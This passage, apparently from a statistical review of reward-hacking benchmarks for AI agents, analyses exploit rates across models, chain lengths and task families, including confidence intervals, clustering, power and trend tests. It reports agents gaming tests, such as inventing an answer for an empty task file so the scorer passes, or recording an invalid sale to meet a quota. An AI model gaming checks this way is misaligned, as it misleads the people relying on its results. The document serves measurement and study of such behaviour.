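| Replication, two sampling settings | Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 | 14.0 and 12.8 points |
| Decomposition | Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 | 9.5 points |
| Second model | gpt-oss-20b | 48 and 96 | 31.5 points |

In the replication with the recommended sampling settings, almost all of the difference between the two versions over the shared steps arose in steps 19 to 24. The versions were equally accurate after six steps and differed by only 2 points after 18. In steps 19 to 24, the failure rate was 1.8% when the task ended at step 24 and 13.4% when it went on to step 48.

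Zhao used the decomposition to test which aspect of length was responsible. A task with twice as many steps has longer lists of coefficients in the prompt and also asks for more answers, so Zhao added a version with the long lists that asked for only the first 24 values. Lengthening the lists caused a drop of 11.5 points. Asking for 48 values instead of 24 caused a drop of only 1.3 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. An extra sentence in some of the prompts accounts for the remaining −3.3 points. For gpt-oss-20b, the drop was 16.9 points from the longer lists and 11.4 from the longer request, though part of the second drop may come from runs that gave no readable answer.

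Zhao also gave Qwen3-8B steps 25 to 48 as a new task, starting from the correct intermediate value. The failure rate in each group of six steps fell to between 1.4% and 4.6%, about the same as in the first 24 steps of a short task, so the later steps were not harder in themselves.

These experiments measured accuracy, not exploits, but they show that "length" can combine several causes with very different effects. If RHB gives agents the instructions for all seven steps at the start, its longer chains also have longer prompts. If agents receive one step at a time, as they probably do in the hardened version, chain length doesn't affect the first prompt, but the context grows as the record of earlier work accumulates.

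### Designs that would isolate length

An evaluator who wants to know whether length itself increases reward hacking has to vary it while keeping the opportunities the same. The main designs lead to different predictions:

| Design | If only the type of step matters | If length matters |
|---|---|---|
| The same final step after zero, two or four earlier steps | The final step has the same exploit rate each time | Its rate rises with the number of earlier steps |
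| Neutral steps inserted before an opportunity | The rate stays the same | The rate rises |
| The same steps in a different order | High rates move with the type of step | Late positions have high rates whatever the step |

Comparing agents on the final step requires that they all start it with the same correct files. If agents reach step five with their own output from the first four steps, some will have faulty files, which makes honest work harder, and others will have dropped out. The harness can avoid both problems by moving agents on even if they failed an earlier step, and by replacing their files with the reference versions before step five. The agent that starts directly at step five gets the same files without the history.

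Zeng and colleagues plan a similar baseline for Multi-step SWE, in which each step would start from a reference solution. In their current results, agents passed 70.2% of the steps that followed a success but only 14.1% of those that followed a failure, which suggests how much inherited errors could matter. Some of this difference must come from the tasks, since a hard project tends to have several hard steps, and the planned baseline would show how much.

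Neutral padding is extra work with nothing to exploit. In RHB, the evaluator could place a few MicroRHB tasks, such as comparing version numbers, before a step with a known weakness. The padding would have to run in the hardened environment so that it added length without adding opportunities to hack. Even then, it would take time, fill the model's context and give the agent more chances to explore. Separate conditions with only irrelevant text, or with work in a folder that the agent can't search for shortcuts, would help separate these effects. The closest existing example is Shen and colleagues' comparison of short and long conversations before a safety-critical request, though it concerns forgotten rules rather than reward hacking.

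Reordering is the most direct answer to the problem with RHB's fifth step. An evaluator could fit the model

log(h / (1 − h)) = α_type + γ × position

where h is the exploit hazard at a step, α_type depends on the type of step, and γ measures the effect of coming one position later. In RHB's main families, each type of step always has the same position, so no amount of data from the present chains can separate α from γ. The steps there depend on one another, which limits how far an evaluator can rearrange them. In the data pipeline, evaluation and the corruption test could change places, because both start from the trained model. MicroRHB allows much more freedom. Five tasks A to E could run in the orders ABCDE, BCDEA, CDEAB, DEABC and EABCD, so that each task appears once in every position.

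The evaluator should also keep time pressure equal in short and long chains by giving each step a fixed time limit and not letting unused time carry over. The evaluator could then shorten the limit in a separate experiment to measure the effect of time pressure.

The announced length should also be the same in every condition, because a longer request reduced accuracy in one of Zhao's two models. The simplest solution is to run only seven-step chains and record the first exploit in each. The evaluator can then measure how the hazard changes from step to step without assuming that agents behave the same way in short tasks. The evaluator would still need to reorder the steps to separate the effect of a step's position from the effect of its type.

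No one seems to have published a curve of exploit rate against chain length for models from late 2026. The closest equivalent is Multi-step SWE, by Zeng and colleagues, which measured the success rate of nine such models, including Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, on 69 chains. The share of steps passed fell from 40.7% in the first fifth of a chain to 27.8% in the last fifth. The graders had strong defences against cheating, but the paper doesn't report how often the agents tried to cheat. The harness continues after a failed step, so agents reach the late steps even when they fail early ones. Auditing the transcripts for attempted exploits would therefore extend the exploit-rate curve to 15 steps, each with a time budget of two to four hours.

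## How uncertain each point on the curve is

Thaman ran five chains per model at each length. If a model cheats in none of its five seven-step chains, its point on the curve is at zero, but its true exploit rate could be as high as 52%. If it cheats in one, the point is at 20%, and the true rate could be from 0.5% to 72%.

These ranges are 95% Clopper–Pearson intervals. A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure that captures the true rate in 95% of repeated studies, and the Clopper–Pearson procedure guarantees at least that share. Its upper limit is the true rate θ at which a result of x or fewer exploits in n chains would happen only 2.5% of the time:

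Σ C(n, k) θ^k (1 − θ)^(n − k) = 0.025, summed over k = 0, …, x

The lower limit is the rate θ at which x or more exploits would happen 2.5% of the time. If x is zero, the lower limit is zero, and the upper limit is the rate at which all n chains would be clean 2.5% of the time, so (1 − θ)^n = 0.025. For five clean chains, this gives an upper limit of 52%.

Evaluators who report error bars for language models mostly use a simpler formula based on the normal distribution. With p̂ as the measured rate, the interval is

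p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

The square root is the standard error, the typical distance between the measured rate and the true one. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends reporting it with every score. The formula works well on benchmarks with thousands of questions, but it fails badly on small samples when the rate is near zero. If a model never cheats in the sample, p̂ and the standard error are both zero, which implies that the model is certain never to cheat.

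The Wilson interval fixes this by using the true rate θ in the standard error. It contains every θ within 1.96 × √(θ(1 − θ)/n) of p̂, so it still has width when p̂ is zero.

| Result | Normal | Wilson | Clopper–Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 5 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 43% | 0% to 52% |
| 1 of 5 | −15% to 55% | 3.6% to 62% | 0.5% to 72% |
| 5 of 65 | 1.2% to 14.2% | 3.3% to 16.8% | 2.5% to 17.0% |
| 38 of 275 | 9.7% to 17.9% | 10.2% to 18.4% | 10.0% to 18.5% |

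The three methods nearly agree at 275 observations but differ greatly at five.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) compared such methods on simulated test results with known true rates in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*. The CLT, or central limit theorem, justifies the normal formula for large samples. Even with 100 questions, the formula's 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one, and consider Clopper–Pearson wider than necessary. The simplest Bayesian interval assumes beforehand that all rates are equally likely and takes the middle 95% of the distribution Beta(1 + x, 1 + n − x). For 0 of 5, this gives 0.4% to 46%.

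This advice needs some care for exploit rates. Bowyer and colleagues drew their true rates evenly from the whole range between 0% and 100%, but most exploit rates are close to zero. The coverage of each method, meaning how often its intervals contain the true rate, can be calculated exactly for five chains:

| True exploit rate | Normal | Wilson | Clopper–Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 34% | 94.6% | 99.5% |
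| 3% | 14% | 86% | 99% |

If the true rate is 3%, the Wilson interval excludes it whenever the model cheats at least once, because the interval's lower limit for 1 of 5 is 3.6%. Clopper–Pearson, which Thaman uses, is therefore a sensible choice for rare exploits and tiny samples, especially if understating the uncertainty would be worse than overstating it. None of these intervals accounts for errors by the exploit detector.

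### Pooled chains and overall rates

Pooling all 13 models gives 65 chains per length. With exploits in five of them, the interval runs from 2.5% to 17.0%. This is much narrower than the interval from one model's five chains, but it applies to an equal mix of these 13 models, not to any single model. A pool with more chains from DeepSeek-R1-Zero and fewer from Claude would have a higher rate.

RHB's overall exploit rates rest on far more data, probably 240 single steps and 35 chains per model. Exploit counts out of 275 reproduce the printed bounds:

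| Model | Printed rate | Printed bounds | Matching count | Its interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 | 0% | at most 1.3% | 0 of 275 | 0% to 1.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 0.1% to 2.6% | 2 of 275 | 0.1% to 2.6% |
| o1 | 6.8% | at least 4.2% | 19 of 275 | 4.2% to 10.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 10.0% to 18.5% | 38 of 275 | 10.0% to 18.5% |

(The bound for o1 is the lowest that Thaman gives for the group of models with high rates.)

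The interval for DeepSeek-R1-Zero's overall rate is 8.5 percentage points wide. At a single chain length, one exploit in five chains gives an interval 71 points wide. RHB therefore provides solid evidence that some models cheat much more than others, but very little evidence of how any one model's rate changes with chain length. Seven in eight of the observations used for the overall rate are single steps, so it is mostly a per-step rate.

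Thaman defends the small samples by pointing out that one episode costs between 5 and 50 dollars on the commercial services that provide the models, and that other studies of this kind have samples of similar size. Thaman also warns readers not to make much of small differences between models with overlapping intervals, and to treat rankings among models with similar rates as only a rough indication of their order.

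The intervals on the overall rates let readers judge which differences are small, but Thaman doesn't list the chain-length curve among the results with intervals or tests. Five chains at each length are too few to reliably establish even whether cheating rises or falls with length. If a model never cheated in the five short chains, it would have to cheat in at least four of the five long ones for the difference to be significant under Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts.

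### Checking whether a printed rate is possible

Small samples allow only certain rates, such as multiples of 20% for five chains.

*The GRIM test* (Brown and Heathers, 2016) checks whether averages published in psychology are possible for the stated sample size. If participants answer in whole numbers, their total must also be a whole number, which limits the possible averages. Of the 71 articles that Brown and Heathers could test, about half contained at least one impossible average. They obtained the data behind nine articles and confirmed at least one reporting error in each.

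The check works on percentages too. With one decimal place, it can find impossible rates in samples of up to about 1,000. For an exploit rate:

1. Multiply the printed rate by the number of observations.
2. Round the result to the nearest whole number, which is the number of exploits.
3. Divide by the number of observations and round to the printed precision.
4. Compare the result with the printed rate.

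RHB appears to have about 60 single steps per model in each task family. Thaman reports a rate of 0.4% for DeepSeek-V3 in the data-pipeline family, but with 60 steps, zero exploits would give 0.0% and one would give 1.7%. All the family rates between 0.3% and 0.8% have the same problem, and none of the 44 non-zero family rates in the paper equals a whole number of exploits out of 60.

The overall rates have a milder version of the problem. The bounds for DeepSeek-V3 match 2 of 275, which is 0.7%, but the printed rate is 0.6%. The bounds for DeepSeek-R1-Zero match 38 of 275, which is 13.8%, but the printed rate is 13.9%.

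A rate can fail this check for innocent reasons. *Assumptions, Borderline Cases, and Misapplications of the GRIM Test in Forensic Metascience* (2026) describes a dispute over a psychology study whose critics had used the wrong denominator. Some averages that seemed impossible were possible because each participant's score was itself an average of two or three ratings. The paper recommends stating any failure conditionally. Here, the family rates are inconsistent with plain shares if each family has 60 steps per model and every step counts equally.

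Either condition could be false. Thaman may have weighted the steps, so that an exploit on some of them counts for less than one sixtieth, or there may be runs that the paper doesn't mention. The lowest printed family rate, 0.3% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, would require at least 286 runs in that family alone, which is more than the 275 that the printed intervals imply for all four families together. With that many runs, the intervals should be narrower. If the rates are weighted, Clopper–Pearson is the wrong method for the intervals, because it applies only to unweighted counts.

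The mismatch doesn't show which number is wrong, if any, and it isn't evidence of misconduct. The abstract on Thaman's ICML page repeats the overall rates of 0.6% and 13.9% but gives no family rates or sample sizes. Before using the family rates, it's worth looking for a later version of the paper or the promised data. The main contrast between models doesn't depend on the family rates, since 2 and 38 exploits out of 275 are far apart however the rates were rounded.

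### Chains that are not independent

All the intervals so far assume that the observations are independent, but repeated runs of one task usually aren't. If a task instance has an answer file in an obvious place, a model that finds it once will probably find it again, so a second run adds less information than a run on a new instance would.

Survey statisticians measure this loss with the design effect:

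1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of observations in each cluster, and ρ is the intraclass correlation, which measures how similar observations in the same cluster are. At ρ = 0 they are no more alike than observations from different clusters, and at ρ = 1 they are identical. The effective sample size is the total number of observations divided by the design effect.

Suppose an evaluator runs 20 task instances five times each, for 100 chains. If ρ is 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.8, and the 100 chains carry as much information as about 56 independent ones. The standard error is multiplied by the square root of 1.8, which makes it about 34% larger.

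Large clusters can make an estimate much less precise even when ρ is small. At ρ = 0.05, running each instance 20 times gives a design effect of 1.95, so the estimate is only as precise as one from about half as many independent runs.

In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) measured ρ on real evaluations, including GSM-Symbolic, which generates many variants of a school maths question from each template. For the small maths model Qiu tested, ρ was about 0.74 within a template. Across repeated draws of 100 problems, the score's standard deviation was 2.7 percentage points when every problem came from a different template and 9.2 points when the problems came from only ten templates. With ten templates, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score in 51% of draws.

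RHB's task instances are much like these variants, since they share a structure and differ only in their seed. But ρ may be quite different for exploits than for correct answers. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks from 12 code repositories, Qiu found a typical ρ of only about 0.04 within a repository. It mostly ranged from 0.007 to 0.073 across the 129 submissions studied, so a value measured on one agent is only a rough estimate for another.

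If RHB's 240 single steps per model come from 40 task instances with six steps each, steps from the same instance may be correlated. With a correlation of ρ = 0.2 between them, the design effect would be 2, and the interval for DeepSeek-R1-Zero would widen from 10.0–18.5% to roughly 8–20%. The interval would still be far above the rates of the best models.

In the pooled curve, the chains also cluster by model. The 13 models' overall rates vary enough to imply a ρ of about 0.05, which gives a design effect of 1.2 for five chains per model. If the same ρ applies to chains, the 65 chains at each length provide as much information as about 54 independent chains. This correction matters only for generalising to other models. Differences between the 13 models add no uncertainty to a statement about those models alone, because all of them are in the sample.

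### Cluster-robust errors and the bootstrap

An evaluator can also estimate the effect of clustering directly from the data. Miller recommends cluster-robust standard errors, which come from the social sciences. Let s be 1 for a chain with an exploit and 0 for a clean one, and s̄ the overall rate. The evaluator adds up the deviations s − s̄ within each cluster, squares each cluster's total, and sums the squares:

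SE = (1/n) × √(Σ (total deviation of cluster c)²), summed over all clusters c

If 10 of the 100 chains in the earlier example with 20 instances contain an exploit, the ordinary standard error is 3.0 percentage points. If the model cheats in all five runs of two instances and in no others, those two clusters each have a total deviation of 5 − 0.5 = 4.5, and the other 18 each have −0.5. The cluster-robust standard error is then √45/100, or 6.7 points. If the ten exploits come from ten different instances, it is 2.2 points. The exploit rate is 10% in both cases, but in the first case the data show little more than that two of the 20 instances are easy to exploit.

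In Miller's examples with Anthropic models, the clustered standard error was 1.1 times the ordinary standard error for one reading-comprehension test and just over three times for another.

The cluster bootstrap reaches a similar result by simulation. The evaluator draws a sample of 20 instances at random from the original 20, allowing repeats, keeps all five runs of each, and recalculates the exploit rate. The evaluator repeats this thousands of times and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. In the example with two bad instances, about 12% of the samples include neither and give a rate of zero. The interval runs from 0% to 25%, compared with 4.9% to 17.6% for a Clopper–Pearson interval that ignores the clusters.

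Both methods need a fair number of clusters. Bowyer and colleagues found that intervals based on clustered errors were too narrow in small samples, and that only a Bayesian model of the clusters had the right coverage at every sample size they tried. In Qiu's tests, 95% cluster-bootstrap intervals contained the true score in 85% of draws with ten templates and 53% of draws with 40 software tasks from two repositories. With 40 tasks from a single repository, they never contained it, because there was only one cluster to resample.

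When a model shows no exploits, both methods give an interval of zero width, even with few clusters. A cautious evaluator can then count instances instead of chains. If a model never cheats in 100 chains from 20 instances, the upper limit is 3.6% when counting 100 independent chains and 16.8% when counting 20 independent instances. The first figure assumes ρ = 0 and the second ρ = 1, so a reasonable limit lies between them. For ρ = 0.2, the effective sample size is 56 chains and the upper limit is about 6.4%.

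This last calculation takes ρ from outside the evaluation, as Qiu recommends when there are few clusters. Qiu estimated ρ from other questions or from earlier submissions, then widened the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect. For scores based on single attempts, this restored coverage on the concentrated samples to 93–98%. With zero exploits, the ordinary interval has no width to scale, so the evaluator should use ρ to adjust the sample size instead.

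### The curve as a whole

Seven 95% intervals don't give 95% confidence in the whole curve. If the points are independent and each interval has exactly 95% coverage, the probability that all seven contain their true rates is 0.95⁷, or about 70%.

A simultaneous band is wide enough to contain the whole true curve in at least 95% of repeated studies. The simplest version, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error by the number of points, so each of the seven intervals has a confidence level of 1 − 0.05/7, or 99.3%. For 0 of 5 chains, the upper limit rises from 52% to 68%. For 5 of 65, the interval widens from 2.5–17.0% to 1.6–20.9%. The correction works even if the points are correlated, as they are when an evaluator follows the same seven-step chains from start to finish. The band is then wider than necessary, and a bootstrap that resamples whole chains can give a narrower one.

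A trend test often makes better use of the data than a comparison of two points. The Cochran–Armitage test asks whether exploits are concentrated at the longer lengths. With n chains at each length L, x_L exploits among them, average length L̄ and overall exploit rate p̄, it calculates

z = Σ (L − L̄) x_L / √(n p̄(1 − p̄) Σ (L − L̄)²)

A value of z beyond ±1.96 is significant at the 5% level. The counts in the following table are invented, but they follow Thaman's description of the pooled curve:

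| Steps | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented exploits in 65 chains | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Expected if the rate is the same at every length | 3.1 | 3.1 | 3.1 | 3.1 | 3.1 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| Expected if the risk is 1.24% at every step | 0.8 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 3.2 | 3.9 | 4.7 | 5.4 |

Fisher's exact test on only the shortest and longest chains (1 of 65 against 5 of 65) gives a p-value of 0.21, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The trend test uses all 455 chains and gives z = 2.5, with a p-value of about 0.01.

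But the same small risk at every step can produce such a trend just by compounding. The last row of the table assumes this constant risk and fits the invented counts very well.

To test whether the risk per step rises, the evaluator needs a constant risk as the baseline. If the risk per step is constant, −log(1 − F(L)) is proportional to L, where F(L) is the any-exploit rate. One can therefore fit the regression

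log(−log(1 − F(L))) = a + b log L

and check whether b differs from 1. A value above 1 means that the curve rises faster than compounding alone would produce. For the invented counts, b is about 1.1, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.2 to 2.0. A slope of 0.2 would mean that most of the risk comes at the first step, and a slope of 2 that the risk per step grows roughly in proportion to the step number. Sixty-five chains per length can't distinguish between these possibilities.

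Because the same models appear at every length, a good trend test should compare lengths within each model. One way is to shuffle the length labels among each model's 35 chains thousands of times and count how often the shuffled data have a trend at least as strong as the real one. This also avoids the normal approximation when exploits are rare. Chains that share a task instance would have to stay grouped in the shuffle.

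### How many chains a study needs

The number of chains depends on what the evaluator wants to show. To show that an exploit rate is below some limit, a one-sided bound is enough. After n clean chains, the 95% upper bound is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For moderately large n, this is close to 3/n. It falls just below 1% at 300 chains, which is 60 times as many as RHB ran per model at each length. A bound of 0.1% would take about 3,000 clean chains. (The 368 clean runs needed for the classifier audit came from a two-sided interval, which is stricter.)

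The plan can fail even if the model meets the limit. A model with a true rate of 0.5% has only a 22% chance of completing 300 chains without an exploit, and a model with a true rate of 0.1% has a 74% chance. To allow for one exploit and still show a rate below 1%, the evaluator needs 473 chains.

Showing that two lengths have different rates requires a power calculation. Power is the probability that a study finds a difference that really exists. For true rates p₁ and p₂ with average p̄, a two-sided test at the 5% level has 80% power if the number of chains at each length is about

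n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

| True rates at the two lengths | Chains needed at each length |
|---|---|
| 5% and 10% | 435 |
| 1% and 2% | about 2,300 |

RHB's pooled data has 65 chains at each length. With samples of that size, a study would detect a true difference between exploit rates of 5% and 10% only about 19% of the time. A non-significant difference between two points on the pooled curve is therefore weak evidence that the rates are equal.

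These numbers assume independent chains. If the evaluator runs each task instance five times and the correlation ρ between runs of the same instance is 0.2, the number of chains needed rises from 435 to 783. Generating new instances from new seeds is better than repeating old ones and takes little extra work. The new instances would still have the same task structures, so a study that aims to describe long tasks in general also needs more than four families.

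Using the same instances at both lengths can reduce uncertainty about the difference between them, provided the evaluator compares the results instance by instance. Miller shows that this pairing removes variation shared by the two results, such as that from an obvious weakness that makes exploits likely at both lengths. The gain depends on how strongly the results are correlated. Qiu suggests estimating the quantities needed for planning from earlier evaluations of the same benchmark, if there are any. Running a pilot just to plan one study may use more model calls than it saves. Qiu's maths pilot used 2,560 calls to plan an evaluation of 1,600.

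At RHB's prices, running 435 chains at each of seven lengths, or 3,045 in total, would cost about $15,000 to $150,000 for a single model. By comparison, RHB's standard results contain roughly 3,575 observations for all 13 models combined. Testing only two lengths would cost about $4,000 to $44,000 but would not show the shape of the curve between them. If exploits were as common as in the invented counts, estimating the slope b to within about 0.3 would take around nine times RHB's pooled sample, or nearly 600 chains per length.

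## Comparing models fairly

RHB's overall exploit rates are precise enough to separate some of its 13 models, but not to rank them all. The intervals in this table assume 275 observations per model and the whole number of exploits closest to the printed rate:

| Model | Tasks solved | Exploit rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 0% | 0% to 1.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.2% | 0% | 0% to 1.3% |
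| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 82.0% | 0.6% | 0.1% to 2.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8% | 0.6% | 0.1% to 2.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 76.1% | 0.8% | 0.1% to 2.6% |
| GPT-4o | 79.5% | 0.9% | 0.1% to 2.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 84.0% | 3.9% | 2.0% to 7.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.2% | 4.6% | 2.5% to 8.0% |
| o1 | 86.7% | 6.8% | 4.2% to 10.6% |
| o3-mini | 82.6% | 7.1% | 4.5% to 11.0% |
| o4-mini | 84.8% | 8.4% | 5.4% to 12.3% |
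| o3 | 87.9% | 11.8% | 8.1% to 16.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2% | 13.9% | 10.0% to 18.5% |

Thaman describes three tiers: near-zero (the two Claude 4.5 models), low (DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o) and high (o1 to DeepSeek-R1-Zero). The intervals separate low from high, since the low tier's reach only 2.6% and the high tier's start at 4.2%. They don't separate near-zero from low, although the paper says they confirm a clean separation between the tiers. Those intervals overlap, and the difference is about two exploits in 275 observations. Even after pooling, 0 exploits in 550 against 8 in 1,100 gives a p-value of about 0.06. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro fall between the low and high tiers, and their intervals overlap with both.

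The order within the low tier means almost nothing. The gap between 0.6% and 0.9% is less than one exploit in 275 observations.

Differences in ability don't explain the ranking. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 88.5% of tasks and o3 solved 87.9%, the two largest shares, but their exploit rates were zero and 11.8%, respectively.

### Testing a difference

If two 95% intervals don't overlap, the difference between the models is usually significant at the 5% level, but it can also be significant when they do overlap. The interval for o1 ends at 10.6% and the one for DeepSeek-R1-Zero starts at 10.0%, yet Fisher's exact test on their 19 and 38 exploits gives a p-value of about 0.01.

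The overlap check is too strict because it assumes that both estimates are wrong by a lot, in opposite directions, at the same time. If two rates have the same standard error, their intervals stop overlapping when the rates are 3.92 standard errors apart. The difference is already significant at 2.77, because independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. An evaluator should therefore calculate an interval for the difference itself:

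p₂ − p₁ ± 1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

For o1 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, this gives 6.9 percentage points, with an interval from 1.8 to 12.0. (With only a handful of exploits, this formula has the same weakness as the normal interval for a single rate, and exact methods are safer.)

A paired comparison of two models can be much more sensitive to differences between them. If both models attempted the same task instances, the evaluator can use McNemar's test, which looks only at the instances where one model exploited and the other didn't. If the models are equally prone to cheat, either one is equally likely to be the one that exploited in each of these instances.

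The models o1 and o3 had about 19 and 32 exploits, and an unpaired Fisher test gives a p-value of about 0.08. If 15 of the exploited instances were common to both models, then o3 alone exploited 17 and o1 alone exploited 4. A split at least this uneven has a probability of only 0.7% in 21 coin tosses. If they had just three exploited instances in common, the split would be 29 to 16, with a p-value of 0.07. The totals are the same in both cases, so only the results for each instance can show which is true. RHB generates its instances from fixed seeds, so the promised logs should allow this comparison if every model received the same seeds.

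Thirteen models also make 78 pairs. If all 13 cheated equally often, up to about four pairs would still differ significantly at the 5% level. The Bonferroni correction requires a p-value below 0.05/78, or 0.00064. Using the counts behind the table, 34 pairs pass. Thirty of them pair one of the six models with the lowest cheating rates with one of the five with the highest. In the other four, Gemini 2.5 Pro differs from both Claude 4.5 models, and DeepSeek-R1-Zero differs from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. No two of the five highest models differ by this standard, not even o1 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Fewer pairs would pass if steps within an instance are correlated.

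A comparison that the evaluator chooses in advance doesn't need a correction for all 78 pairs of models. Thaman compared the two DeepSeek models in a separate experiment from the sweep of all 13 models, and the difference between them, 2 exploits versus 38, would remain significant even with that correction.

### A higher rate and a steeper rise

Thaman's statement that exploit rates rise much more steeply with chain length in reasoning models is a claim about slope, and a higher overall rate doesn't establish it. The usual test is a regression with an interaction, a term that allows the effect of length to differ between groups:

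log(F / (1 − F)) = α + βL + γR + δLR

F is the any-exploit rate at length L, and R is 1 for reasoning models and 0 for the others. β is the slope for the other models, γ shifts the whole line for reasoning models, and δ is the additional slope for reasoning models. The claim is that δ is greater than zero, but the paper's list of key results with intervals and tests does not include δ.

The answer can depend on the scale. RHB's hard variants show this with real numbers, though for difficulty rather than length:

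| Model | Standard | Hard | Increase in points | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% | 3.3 | 6.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% | 8.4 | 1.8 |

Harder work affected DeepSeek-R1-Zero more in percentage points but DeepSeek-V3 far more in odds, although two exploits are a weak basis for the factor of 6.7. Percentage points suit someone who deploys an agent and wants to know how many more jobs will contain an exploit. They are a poor choice for finding out whether length acts more strongly on one kind of model, because when a model's exploit rate starts near zero, even a large multiple of it can be a small rise in percentage points.

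For chains, the scale −log(1 − F) is more suitable because it is proportional to length when the risk per step is constant. With a constant risk of either 0.2% or 3% per step, it grows exactly sevenfold from one step to seven, while the odds grow by factors of 7.0 and 7.7 respectively. An interaction on this scale would mean that length affects reasoning models in some way beyond compounding the risk per step.

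RHB has too little data to show whether exploit rates rise faster with chain length in some groups of models than in others. The six models with the lowest rates ran 210 chains in total, and at a risk of 0.2% per step, only about two of those would contain an exploit, which is too few to estimate a slope. Measuring the rise in percentage points doesn't solve the problem. If the risk per step were 3% for the five reasoning models and 0.2% for the six lowest, the rise from one step to seven would differ by 15 points, but the margin of error with RHB's sample would be about 17. Using all seven lengths would reduce that margin somewhat. Four of the five reasoning models come from OpenAI, so even a precisely measured difference might reflect one company's training.

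### The DeepSeek siblings

DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero have the same architecture and pretraining, the long initial phase in which a model learns to predict text. V3's post-training relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, while R1-Zero went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning (RL). Thaman ran both on the same tasks and found an exploit rate of 0.6% for V3 and 13.9% for R1-Zero, a difference of 13.3 percentage points (interval 8.9 to 17.4).

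The comparison between R1-Zero and V3 is good evidence that post-training matters, because the two models share nearly everything else, but it doesn't show that RL is the cause. R1-Zero received RL, but it also didn't receive the supervised training that V3 had, which may have taught V3 to do tasks in the expected way. Thaman similarly calls the comparison observational because the whole post-training pipeline differs.

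R1-Zero had the higher rate in all four task families:

| Family | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Data pipeline | 0.4% | 12.1% |
| Log forensics | 0.8% | 14.0% |
| Performance | 0.7% | 15.8% |
| Reconstruction | 0.5% | 13.5% |

Thaman puts the probability of four such gaps arising by chance below 10⁻⁵, assuming independence, but doesn't show the calculation. The direction of the gaps alone can't produce so small a number. If the models were equally prone to cheat, R1-Zero would have the higher rate in any one family about half the time, and in all four with probability (1/2)⁴, or 1 in 16. Thaman may have calculated 0.05⁴, about 6 in a million, which is the chance that four independent tests would all be significant at the 5% level if the models didn't differ. That calculation is legitimate, but it uses the size of the gaps as well as their direction.

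The difference between these two models is beyond doubt either way. But the four families give four measurements of the same two models, so the sample for judging what RL does to models in general is a single pair.

Thaman therefore adds comparisons between models within other companies. The rate rises from 0.9% for GPT-4o to between 6.8% and 11.8% for OpenAI's reasoning models, from 0.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 4.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 3.9% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Thaman acknowledges that the models in these comparisons differ in much more than RL. The Anthropic comparison is the weakest, because the paper elsewhere describes Claude 3.7 Sonnet as an intermediate case, and the Claude 4.5 models were also trained partly with RL. If anything, their zero rates suggest that a developer can use RL without producing a model that cheats often on tasks like these.

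Thaman also calls the OpenAI results a "monotonic gradient". But the paper has no independent measure of how much RL each model received, and the exploit counts are small: only about 19 for o1, 20 for o3-mini and 23 for o4-mini.

### More pairs and more reasoning

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of open models in which, by their account, the second model was trained from the first. In three pairs, the first was an ordinary language model and the second had been through RL for reasoning: DeepSeek's R1 (from V3), Mistral's Magistral 1.2 (from Medium 3) and QwQ-32B (from Qwen 2.5 32B). In the fourth, the first was an OLMo model already trained on examples of reasoning, and the second had also been through RL and DPO, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers.

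Each model was tested in eight settings. In one, an agent has to fill in answers for a list of tasks, but the file for one task is empty, and the scoring code checks only that every task has an answer in the right format. The agent games the test if it invents an answer instead of reporting the problem. In another, a salesperson's agent can reach its quota only by recording an invalid sale.

The second model had the higher rate in all four pairs. The relative increase ranged from 32%, for OLMo, to 170%. Averaged over the pairs, the increase was 301% in coding settings and 43% in other settings.

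In the DeepSeek pair, R1 gamed its tests 56% more often than V3, or about 1.6 times as often. In RHB, R1-Zero's rate was 23 times V3's. R1 and R1-Zero are different models, and the tests differ too. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues designed many of their exploits to require little skill, which gives weaker models more opportunity to use them. A starting rate well above zero also limits how large the ratio can be. Results from several developers' models now support the direction of the effect, but its size clearly depends on the test.

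Two of the eight settings measure a difference between two conditions and replace negative values with zero, which can make models that behave less predictably look slightly worse. In the customer-service setting, for example, the score is how much more often the model withholds a rating link from angry customers than from friendly ones. If a model withholds it from 20% of each group and the evaluator runs 100 conversations per group, chance alone would produce an average score of about 2%, because positive errors count and negative ones don't.

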